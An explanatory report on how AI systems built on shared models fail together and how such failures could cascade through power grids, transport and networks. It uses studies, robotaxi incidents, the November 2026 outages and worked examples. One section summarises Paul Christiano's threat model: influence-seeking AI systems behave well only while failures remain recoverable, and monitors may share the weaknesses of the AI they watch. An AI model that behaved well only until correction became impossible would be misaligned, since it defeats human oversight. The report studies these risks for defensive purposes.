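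Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the key were wrong and each model also erred independently on 6% of cases, the measured correlation would be about 0.21. If 5% of the key were wrong, those mistakes alone could produce nearly all of the 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly changed their results, but they tested this on weaker models, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect.

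Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that allowed for the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would again look like a failure by every model.

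### Copies of one model

An agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" to describe agents built on the same or similar models failing on the same inputs. In their invented example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents all derive from one model. Criminals find a pattern that the model misreads, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The institute's explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, therefore advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

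In a common-cause failure, several AI systems fail for the same underlying reason. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents accept and repeat each other's mistakes, which is closer to a cascade. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can develop correlated errors and converging preferences by interacting, so a group that starts out diverse may not stay diverse.

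Reid's example is hypothetical, but Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured the overlap in agents' failures in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They note that Hammond and colleagues had listed correlated failure among agents with the same base model as a concern in a 2025 survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In 18,000 trials, one agent did part of a task and handed it to a second, and a fixed program checked whether each had broken the task's rules. The first agent failed on 38% to 39% of tasks.

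| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 37% | 36% | 15% |
| Different model, same company | 51% | 38% | 20% |
| Different model, different company | 37% | 33% | 14% |

When the first agent failed, a second agent running the same model succeeded only 8% of the time, and one running another company's model succeeded 13% of the time. This may be partly because the second agent had to work with whatever the first one produced. But in a separate test where agents could not see each other's work, two copies of the same model both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using a different model reduced the association between failures in every arrangement tested, but choosing one from a different company did not reliably reduce it further.

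Adding more copies helps very little. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured error correlations in four families of small models and found an average of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n agents into the number of independent agents that would provide the same amount of information:

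effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent agents, and 1,000 copies to 1.5. Begin and colleagues ran simulated betting markets with up to 40 copies of one model, and the markets were about as accurate as a single copy.

They attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. In one model, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues tried a related kind of training on three different models, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results can be right if such training increases the similarity between copies of one model but not between different models, though the training methods also differed.

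### Shared inputs

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, show how a trivial detail in a prompt can make copies of an AI model act in unison. Four copies of GPT-6 Sol each had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best when about a third of its members took part. The trivial detail was an identification number in each prompt, which had nothing to do with the task.

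The agents tended to take part when their random number fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent received a separate number, the group did about as well as if its members had chosen independently. When all four received the same number, they made the same choice 91% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if they had chosen independently. Each agent still took part about a third of the time on average, so testing one agent alone would not reveal that their choices matched.

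With identical instructions but no identification number, the four agents agreed only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. Separate numbers did not always prevent agreement. Numbers generated in the same millisecond began with the same digits, and 95% of the agents that received them took part. When agents shared a number, telling them to choose randomly and independently reduced agreement only to 61%. Giving each agent its own random draw worked much better, because every agent then took part exactly when its draw was below one-third.

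False information can have a similar effect. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders could see a share's true value along with a stream of commentary. When the commentary was neutral, the traders pushed the price towards the true value, and adding more traders made the price more accurate. When they instead read false claims that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error in a market made up entirely of AI traders was five to seven times the baseline. All the traders saw the same commentary in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm arose because they all saw the same false information.

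### Shared providers

Models that make different mistakes can still become unavailable together. The 67 models Chen studied came from 21 providers, but all were listed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Tieman and Markou used OpenRouter to reach 29 of their 38 models. An OpenRouter outage would have cut off most or all of the models in both studies.

Software can detect when a model is unavailable and switch to a backup, but a misbehaving model's wrong answers may look just like right ones. A backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the same service, and an outage can still do harm if people rely on the model for something urgent.

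Shared settings can also disable a model without an outage. Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 trials of a Meta model with settings fixed in advance, and 1,352 of its responses were empty. Any company that applies one configuration to all its agents runs the same risk.

### Do copies fail at the same moment?

Most of these studies compare models' responses to the same question or task. In practice, the failures would be simultaneous only if many copies also met that task within one recovery time. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the model's answers were independent draws, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.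 Copies doing different work may therefore fail at different times unless something else links them.

Copies in real use also receive different instructions and documents. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. More randomness in the answers also lowered the correlation. Permissions also limit the damage from a shared mistake. If two copies both wrongly conclude that a file is unnecessary, only the one with permission to delete files can delete it.

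A correlation of 0.56 between models' judgments of text is little guide to how often they would commit destructive acts together. Choosing a wrong answer on a test takes one step, while damaging a power station would usually take a series of actions and access to its controls. But if a model did have a harmful tendency that some condition triggered, every copy would probably have it, and an attacker could try to send the trigger to many copies at once.

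### Robotaxis

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, show how the timing of failures depends on the trigger. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several had driven past closed ramps into construction zones, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The recalled cars shared the risk, but each had to encounter a closed ramp before it could fail, so the incidents did not happen all at once. The recall was Waymo's second in two months, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The earlier flaw, which let cars drive into flooded roads, is more likely to make many cars fail together because one storm can flood many roads in a city on the same day.

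On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some lost power and had to be towed, and Waymo blamed the congestion, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. The traffic jam was the common cause, and it affected only a small fraction of Waymo's cars. But cars with flat batteries could not drive away when the traffic cleared, so they added to the jam until they were towed.

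Robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025. An outage can turn off traffic lights across a whole district, so every robotaxi there may meet the same unusual situation within minutes.

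## How could simultaneous AI failures cascade through infrastructure?

In San Francisco's blackout, a power grid failure stalled the robotaxis. AI can start or enlarge a cascade only if failures also travel from AI into power, communications, transport or water. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure's dependence on AI is growing quickly. They describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect AI to replace many workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

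### AI that advises on operations or runs them

The risks of using AI to manage a power grid depend on the job it does. An AI that forecasts demand does harm only if operators act on its forecasts. Suppose a grid needs 40,000 megawatts and the forecast is 2% too low. The grid is 800 megawatts short, which its reserve can probably cover. If four connected grids of this size use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, they are 3,200 megawatts short in total, and none has power to spare for its neighbours. But a forecasting error usually builds up over hours, so operators have time to start more power stations. An AI that switches equipment directly may cause a failure before operators can respond.

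Air traffic control currently uses AI in an advisory role. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US system, reportedly installed an AI-supported planning tool called SMART in November 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that SMART is connected to the core radar and tracking systems, according to security analyst Adam Segal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*. If Duffy is right, a mistake by SMART could delay flights but could not blank a controller's screen. The AI in Waymo's robotaxis has much more direct control.

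### Agents that write and install software

An AI agent with permission to install software can affect infrastructure that no AI operates. If it sends a faulty update to a hundred water plants, the plants can fail together even though their pumps run on ordinary programs. CrowdStrike's 2024 update crashed millions of computers, and it would have done so whether a person or an AI had written it. AI changes how much new software arrives and how quickly.

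That speed is most visible in security. Segal reports that in the weeks before mid-November 2026, researchers used AI tools to find major flaws in PHP and Java, which thousands of businesses and governments use. Attackers have the same tools, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, cite Google's announcement that it had for the first time identified attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no person involved. A flaw in widely used code, or a bad patch for it, lets one attack hit many organisations at once.

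### Demand that moves in step

Software can also disturb a grid by switching customers' equipment on or off. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, already chooses when to charge the cars of customers on one of its tariffs, to use cheaper power. If many AI schedulers read the same price or the same false forecast, they may all act at the same moment, as the four agents did when Ezaki and colleagues gave them a shared number. A simple scheduling program with no language model can make the same kind of mistake.

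Data centres are much larger loads, and they have already disconnected from a grid simultaneously. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. NERC's review found that data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power. Some of their protection systems switched them to backup after three voltage dips within a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them manually.

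This was a power-protection event, and no AI model made an error. The sudden loss of demand raised frequency slightly and voltage more noticeably, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. The risk resembles the one from the German solar panels, except that the grid loses demand instead of generation. NERC warned in a white paper the following year that large computing loads can disconnect or change their demand too fast for operators to follow. In September 2025, it issued an alert recommending better studies and tests of such loads.

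An AI failure could have a similar effect without a short circuit. Suppose 20 data centres of 100 megawatts each run the same AI service at 90% of full power. If a faulty update stops the service and their power use falls to 30% of full power, the grid loses 1,200 megawatts of demand. Demand would jump back up when the service restarted.

### When the repair tools fail too

AI can also prolong a failure it didn't cause if the people making repairs depend on it. On 12 November 2026 an outage at Microsoft disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with Teams (workplace communication), Defender (computer security) and Intune (remote device management), according to the company's final report (Microsoft, 2026). An organisation that relied on Copilot to diagnose faults and Teams to coordinate the repair could have lost both on the same day.

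Losing an AI tool matters most where people have stopped practising the work it does. If engineers take two hours to find a fault with AI and six without it, losing the tool triples that part of the recovery time. Engineers who could have handled two failures three hours apart separately would then have to work on both at once.

### Can power and AI bring each other down?

Pendleton and colleagues stress that the dependence runs both ways. AI needs data centres, which need power and water, and it needs telecommunications to reach its users. If AI helps to run those same services, a failure could pass around the loop as follows:

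1. A faulty AI system misleads or disables part of the grid's control system.
2. Part of the grid loses power.
3. Data centres or telephone exchanges in the area run out of backup power.
4. Other AI tools stop working, including some that control rooms use.
5. More of the grid fails, or repairs take longer.

How much this feedback loop adds depends on the number of AI services each failed substation disables, multiplied by the number of substations each failed service disables. Suppose 100 failed substations disable ten AI services on average, and each failed service disables another 0.2 substations. The first 100 failures lead to two more, then to 0.04, so the loop adds only about 2% to the total. If each AI service instead controlled enough equipment to disable nine substations, the first 100 failures would lead to 90 more, then 81, and eventually 1,000 in all. The total is larger because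 more substations depend on each AI service, even though each failed substation disables the same number of services on average.

These numbers are invented, and several things weaken the loop in practice. Data centres have batteries and generators, so a short blackout is mostly over before they lose power. An AI service can run in another region, although the control room still needs a working connection to it. A data centre that shuts down during a power shortage also relieves the grid, just as a stopped train does. These factors make the loop more likely to prolong a long blackout, as the communication failures did in Italy, than to spread a fast one.

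### Half a million chargers

A worked example shows how much timing can matter when the fault is an accident. Imagine that an AI agent sends a faulty update to 500,000 home car chargers, and that the update makes each one start charging at once. Each charger draws 7 kilowatts, so demand rises by 3,500 megawatts, or 3.5 gigawatts. The example assumes that:

- every charger has a car plugged in that was not charging and needs 35 kilowatt-hours, or five hours at full power;
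- all the chargers are on one synchronized grid and reach full power within a second or so, with no random delay;
- local fuses and transformers can carry the extra load;
- no other demand or generation changes at that moment;
- the grid has its normal reserve, and nothing else has used any of it.

A sudden rise in demand affects a grid's frequency in the same way as losing the same amount of generation. The extra 3,500 megawatts exceed continental Europe's fast reserve of 3,000, though not by enough to make load shedding certain. A smaller grid would be at serious risk. On Britain's grid, with the stored energy estimated for 9 August 2019, the frequency would initially fall by about 0.45 hertz per second. At that rate it would reach the load-shedding threshold in under three seconds. The fast reserve that day covered only 1,000 megawatts and had up to ten seconds to respond.

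Now suppose that each of the 500,000 chargers has the same fault once, at a random time during a year. About 1,370 start wrongly each day, and they would draw 9.6 megawatts if they all ran at once. Each stops after five hours, when the car is full, so the unwanted demand on the grid averages only about 2 megawatts.

| | All at once | Spread over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chargers that start wrongly | 500,000 | 500,000 |
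| Energy they draw, gigawatt-hours | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Extra demand | 3,500 MW at the peak | 2 MW on average |

The faults use the same amount of energy in both cases, but in the second case grid operators would not notice them. This assumes that each car stops drawing power once it is full. If each faulty charger kept drawing 7 kilowatts for the rest of the year, demand would still be 3,500 megawatts higher by December, although operators would have had months to plan for it.

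The least realistic assumption is that every charger has a car waiting. If only a fifth did, the company would need 2.5 million chargers to produce the same jump. Weak local networks could also limit the effect on the main grid, though some streets would lose power. But the company could make things worse by correcting its mistake too abruptly. If it cancelled the command after operators had raised generation or shed load, 3,500 megawatts of demand would disappear and the frequency would rise sharply.

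### From one shock to many failures

In the charger example, one update causes all the failures. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a less direct path. A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those in their training. They behave badly, which makes the disturbance larger and pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Christiano thought society would probably fix small versions of the problem, and that this could allow automation to grow until nobody could recover from a large one.

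This scenario combines a common cause with a cascade. The systems share a weakness because training prepared none of them for the new conditions, and each failure helps create those conditions for other systems. In branching-model terms, the propagation rate rises as the disturbance grows, much as it did in Ohio in 2003.

Christiano's main concern, however, was AI systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems have a reason to behave as long as society can recover from failures and retrain or remove the systems responsible. They lose that reason once a failure would be too large to recover from. One could reasonably object that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse and might try to prevent it. But this objection doesn't apply to a purely accidental cascade, in which no system wants anything to fail.

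In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagined a world in which AI runs much of the critical infrastructure and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. If the monitors share a weakness with the systems they watch, they may fail just when people need them. An audience member pointed out that it would also be dangerous if every PID controller, a simple device that keeps things like temperature and pressure steady, failed at once. Christiano agreed that such claims are not very striking and said the dispute is over whether AI systems might want to take over. He also thought that people would "probably be OK" if all the deep-learning systems then in use turned against them, though AI has spread a great deal since.

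The PID example also helps in judging the risk of accidental simultaneous failure. Modern life already depends on many devices that would cause a disaster if they all stopped together, and they almost never do. The important question is whether AI makes simultaneous failure more likely. Copies of one model do share mistakes, but the evidence comes mostly from tests and simulations, in which the models all receive the same task.

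### Harms that use up the same capacity

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers a broader set of harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents in infrastructure. Bales argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total is large enough to be a catastrophe. By catastrophe Bales means human extinction or something comparably permanent, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

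In the second step, which is the one relevant to cascades, Bales argues that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, for instance, Britain's health service had little spare capacity. A wave of cyberattacks could similarly occupy the engineers who would otherwise repair a failed water system.

Bales also explains how AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause worse accidents, if it underpins connected systems that fail as a whole. Suppose people running a hundred plants cause ten separate failures a year, while one AI running all of them fails once in 20 years but stops every plant. With the AI, the average falls from ten plant failures a year to five. But a region that can cope with losing three plants at once would still be safer with the people, as long as their failures stayed separate.

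In the polycrisis argument, Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to study. The paper concentrates on how things could go wrong, but acknowledges that harms can also offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. Bales therefore explains the mechanism well but gives little idea of how likely it is. The argument that several failures would slow repairs is also much stronger than the argument that overstretched repair crews could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

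*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) emphasizes slow accumulation, in which smaller AI harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. On this view, spreading failures over time offers no protection if society doesn't recover between them.

### The US outages of November 2026

Six prominent organisations in the United States had serious computer failures within about a week in November 2026. Many people suspected a cyberattack or AI.

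| Date | Organisation | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and many other services | A hidden software defect, exposed by high load |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and communications at control centres | A badly installed router on a flawed fibre line |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions | A technical bug |
| By 17 November | United Airlines | Internal systems, delaying departures | An internal system outage |
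| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

The Microsoft outage was a cascade much like those in power grids. According to the company's preliminary report, described in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), an update in July put a defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's services, but it caused no trouble for more than three months. The day before the outage, nearly 14% of gateway capacity went out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16% more work if traffic was evenly shared. Then a problem with Teams shifted its traffic onto the same gateways. When American traffic reached its daily peak, the defect made some servers stop responding.

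Microsoft's software redirected traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, which then became overloaded and stopped too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced over five times its normal load. When engineers restarted servers, returning traffic soon made them fail again, so the system was stuck in a cycle of failure. The effects lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

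Microsoft's final report attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. It says that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak would together have been harmless without the defect. All three had to overlap to expose it. The outage is good evidence that timing matters in computer networks as well as in power grids, but neither version of the report attributes the outage to AI.

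The FAA's failure spread from communications to transport. Technicians tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. They tried again on 13 November, and one of them forced the installation through although a flaw in the fibre line was preventing the router from being configured properly. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress this account. The router overwhelmed the network with messages, which made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The disruption at times affected both primary and backup lines. The FAA halted flights across the country for longer than at any time since September 2001.

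L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Both explanations may be accurate. In both, one faulty connection disabled distant control centres, and neither involves the AI planning tool.

The technical issue at JPMorgan Chase affected other banks' customers, but probably less widely than the first reports suggested. Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026) lists complaints from customers of Bank of America, U.S. Bank and others. However, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bank of America's own services had no problem, and that the trouble was concentrated among Chase customers and people at other banks trying to deal with Chase. The operator of Zelle, a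 payment network that several large banks own, said the network itself was working. People whose payments to Chase customers stalled may well have blamed their own banks.

### Were the outages connected?

Segal concludes that all the public evidence points to separate technical causes. The evidence is good for Microsoft, which traced its failure to a particular defect, and for the FAA, which traced its failure to a particular router. It is weaker for the others, whose explanations are too brief to rule out many other causes. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that nobody had attributed any of the outages to an attack.

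Six outages in a week could be chance, depending on how common such outages are. If they happen independently at an average of one a week, a week with six or more comes about once in 32 years. If the average is two a week, it comes about every 14 months. There is no agreed count of these outages, and after the first few failures reporters also pay attention to ones they would normally ignore.

The outages could still share an indirect cause. The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix flaws discovered by AI. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Senator Mark Warner also linked the outages to the speed at which AI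 is changing cybersecurity.

The outage of the NSA's classified network is the best case for this claim. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected it to patching of PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). A source confirmed this connection, but it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Researchers had recently used AI to find major flaws in PHP, so AI's involvement is plausible but unproven.

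The claim fits Microsoft and the FAA badly. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, in an update it rolled out over several weeks, and the FAA was replacing old equipment. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) rates two of the newspaper's claims unproven and one misleading. It also says the official explanations contradict the newspaper, which is too strong in the NSA's case because Clayton himself blamed patching. VandeHei and Allen overstate AI's role when they call it the most likely explanation for the whole wave, since their own list of causes includes routine updates to old equipment.

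If the patching claim is even partly right, AI can cause correlated failures while working as intended. Suppose 2,000 large organisations use the same flawed code and each hurried patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a major outage. If they all patch within a week, they would cause two major outages that week on average. If they spread the work over a year, there would be about one every six months. But leaving a known flaw open for a year gives attackers time to use it, so organisations can't simply choose the slower schedule.

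### Has AI caused a cascade across sectors?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI failure starting a cascade across infrastructure sectors. The FAA outage spread from communications to transport, but the known cause was a router. Waymo's stranded cars blocked other traffic, which shows that an AI-run service can spread disruption within a city's transport system, but the disruption did not reach power or water. The data centres in Virginia affected the grid without any AI error.

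The record could miss a small role for AI in an infrastructure failure. A company that announces only a "technical issue" doesn't reveal who or what wrote the faulty software, and the NSA is unlikely to publish a full account. AI's role would be harder to miss in a cascade that disabled power, water and communications across a region, because investigators would spend months tracing it. The absence of any such case on record is therefore reasonable evidence that none has happened, but it is weak evidence of how rare one would be, because AI has had an important role in infrastructure for only a short time.

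## What keeps a burst of failures from becoming a cascade?

Engineers can keep failures apart in time, make the parts less alike, add margin, contain the damage, or restore the system faster. All of these remedies cost money, and some make others less effective.

### Staged software updates

A staged update goes to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. These groups are called deployment rings. Suppose a company updates 1% of its million computers and waits a day. If the update crashes every computer that installs it, 10,000 computers crash instead of a million.

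In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. The company had not released updates of that kind in stages. In its analysis of the failure, it promised to do so, starting with a small test group, and to give customers more control over when updates arrive. *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes how Microsoft met security companies that September to compare release practices. Microsoft has since made some of those practices compulsory for security companies in its partner programme. They must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Dark Reading's *Microsoft Boosts Device Security With Windows Resiliency Initiative* reports that CrowdStrike endorsed the initiative. Microsoft is also moving security products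 out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one program's error can crash the whole computer.

The early rings of a staged software rollout need to resemble the later ones. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told CRN that rings guard against "false assumptions" about location and hardware. A test on office laptops in one country could miss a fault that crashes hospital servers in another.

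A staged release reveals only faults that appear soon after installation. The defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage was released gradually but caused no trouble for months. A staged release would also have missed the problem with the 50.2-hertz shutoff setting in German solar inverters, because the grid's frequency almost never rises that high.

Releasing a patch more slowly also leaves security holes open longer. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing every computer, and each day without it brings a 1 in 5,000 chance of an attack that does equal damage. If a trial on a few machines would reveal any fault, waiting up to five days for the result is worthwhile. If attackers become ten times faster, raising the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 500, that limit falls to half a day.

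Microsoft suggests that users of its Defender security software put low-value machines in the early update rings and high-value machines in the later ones. This protects the most important machines from a bad update but leaves them open to attack the longest.

### Staggered settings and random delays

Machines that react to a shared signal need different settings rather than different update times. German solar systems used to disconnect together at 50.2 hertz, but they now switch off in stages, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. If the 9,000 megawatts of solar power at risk had settings spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 hertz, a rise to 50.3 would disconnect only 900 megawatts. By about 50.42 hertz, enough systems would have disconnected to remove a surplus of 2,000 megawatts. Under the old settings, all 9,000 would have disconnected at 50.2,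 turning that surplus into a large shortage.

BMWi, the German economy ministry, explains that a 2012 ordinance required local grid companies to carry out and pay for the retrofit, and required owners to cooperate. FNN's cost estimate works out at roughly €200 to €560 per system. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the companies had changed 200,000 systems by August 2014. About 90,000 medium-sized systems were due to be finished that May, but the work ran late because it involved so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers.

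The retrofit left out systems of 10 kilowatts or less. NS Energy reports that the experts who proposed this limit wanted to keep the programme cost-effective. The limit was sensible because the grid can absorb a simultaneous loss smaller than its reserve.

Random delays give similar protection when many devices switch on together. If the 500,000 car chargers in the earlier example each waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by 350 megawatts a minute instead of by 3,500 megawatts within about a second. The eventual total would be the same, but operators would have time to start more generation. Britain has required a random delay in new home chargers since 2022. The protection is weaker if the delay is part of the same software as the charger's other functions, because a faulty update could remove it.

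### Different designs and suppliers

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Software engineers have long hoped that such programs would fail independently, and Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

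Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

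About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities.

The published results are also enough to calculate how much voting would have helped. The table averages over every possible group of three programs, and a group fails whenever at least two of its programs are wrong.

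| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs voting | 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |

Voting would therefore have cut failures to about a nineteenth, but assuming independence would have made the system look more than 30 times safer than it was. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, and they said their result might not extend to other programs. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misreporting what they had done.

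Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when a system must be extremely reliable. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, observing a single failure would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But a single model may repeat the same mistakes in every version it writes. Mixing models helps somewhat. With the error correlations Begin and colleagues measured in betting markets, ten copies of one small model are equivalent to 1.4 independent agents, and ten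 different models to about 2.2. Those models were making predictions, so the figures for writing code could be quite different.

Diversity also introduces new faults. A company that splits its computers evenly between two security products receives faulty updates from two suppliers, so it has trouble about twice as often, though each incident stops only half of its computers. This helps if the company can work with half of them, but makes things worse if every job needs computers from both halves.

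Disagreement between two versions of a program can be useful even without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A train can usually stop safely, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state, because shutting it down causes the blackout that engineers are trying to prevent.

### More reserve and backup power

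Extra reserve protects against failures of any origin, but it is expensive for rare events. To cover the roughly 2,000 megawatts that Britain lost on 9 August 2019, the operator would have needed twice the reserve it had, which would have added £132 million a year if the cost had risen in proportion. Even if such a loss happened every year, that would be about £115 for each customer who lost power, and the power cuts lasted 45 minutes at most. Trains were disrupted for much longer, which makes the extra reserve somewhat easier to justify. Still, at least 500 megawatts of the loss came from small generators with over-sensitive protection, and changing their settings reduces the loss itself.

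Backup power keeps each user running for a while when the grid fails, but everyone's backup starts running down at the same moment. In a long blackout, 50 hospitals that each have fuel for 48 hours will all need deliveries within the same two days, when roads and fuel pumps may not be working normally either.

### Load shedding and islands

Load shedding needs a trigger that matches the failure. A trigger based on frequency worked in Britain in 2019 but not in Spain in 2025, where the problem was voltage.

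Operators or relays can split a grid into islands so that a disturbance in one can't reach the others. Separation at the French border had roughly this effect in 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that a small area of southwest France had brief disruptions, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. In 2003, most of New England kept its power after separating from New York.

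Both places were lucky in where the grid split. New England could generate enough power for itself, whereas Italy was left far short of power when it was cut off in 2003. A planned split should therefore cut the grid where little power is flowing, and those points shift with demand and the weather.

Islands also lose their neighbours' reserves. Suppose four connected regions each risk losing a 1,000-megawatt power station. If only one station fails at a time, the regions can share 1,000 megawatts of reserve. If they were islands, each would need its own 1,000 megawatts, or 4,000 in total. Permanent separation would be very wasteful, so it makes more sense to keep the connections and prepare to open them in an emergency. But the emergency may move too fast for that, as it did in North America in 2003.

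### Reinforced nodes in coupled networks

A cluster cut off from the rest of the network keeps working only if it has its own supplies. Buldyrev and colleagues assume in their model that it has none, so every node outside the giant component fails. In *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016) instead give some randomly chosen nodes an alternative source, such as a local generator or a satellite link, that can keep the cluster around them working.

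If r is the share of reinforced nodes in each network, the earlier formula for the working fraction m becomes:

m = p(1 − (1 − r)exp(−km))²

As before, p is the fraction of pairs that survive the initial failure, and k is the average number of links per node. The new factor, 1 − r, is there because a reinforced node doesn't need a link to other working nodes. With four links per node, the formula gives:

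| Pairs removed at the start | Still working, none reinforced | Still working, 20% reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 0% | 24% |
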